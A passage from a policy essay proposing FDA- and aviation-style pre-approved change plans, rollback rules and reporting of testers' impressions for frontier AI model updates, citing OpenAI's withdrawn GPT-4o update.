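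A plan, like a safety case, needs someone to reject it if it is vague. The FDA can ask for revisions or authorise the device without the plan. The EU's AI Office could perhaps do the same for frontier developers if it had enough staff.

The approach is more promising for changes around the model, where the developer knows what it intends to do. A system card could state, for example, that the company may double the computing power used per answer as long as the model's score on hacking tests stays within 5% of the last one reported. It could also allow changes to a filter if the filter still blocks at least 98% of test requests about biological weapons. Any unlisted change would need a report, much as aviation treats a change as major unless it qualifies as minor.

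Developers could also follow the FDA's suggestion that device makers decide in advance when they would restore an earlier version. OpenAI withdrew its update quickly without having published such a rule, but a company under more commercial pressure might hesitate, especially if users liked the new version.

Open-ended testing and a backstop report are probably the best protection against abilities and behaviour that nobody listed. Some testers' impression that GPT-4o felt slightly off was a better sign of the problem than any of the scores. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good. If companies also had to include these impressions in their regular reports, outsiders could follow up doubts that the company had overruled.
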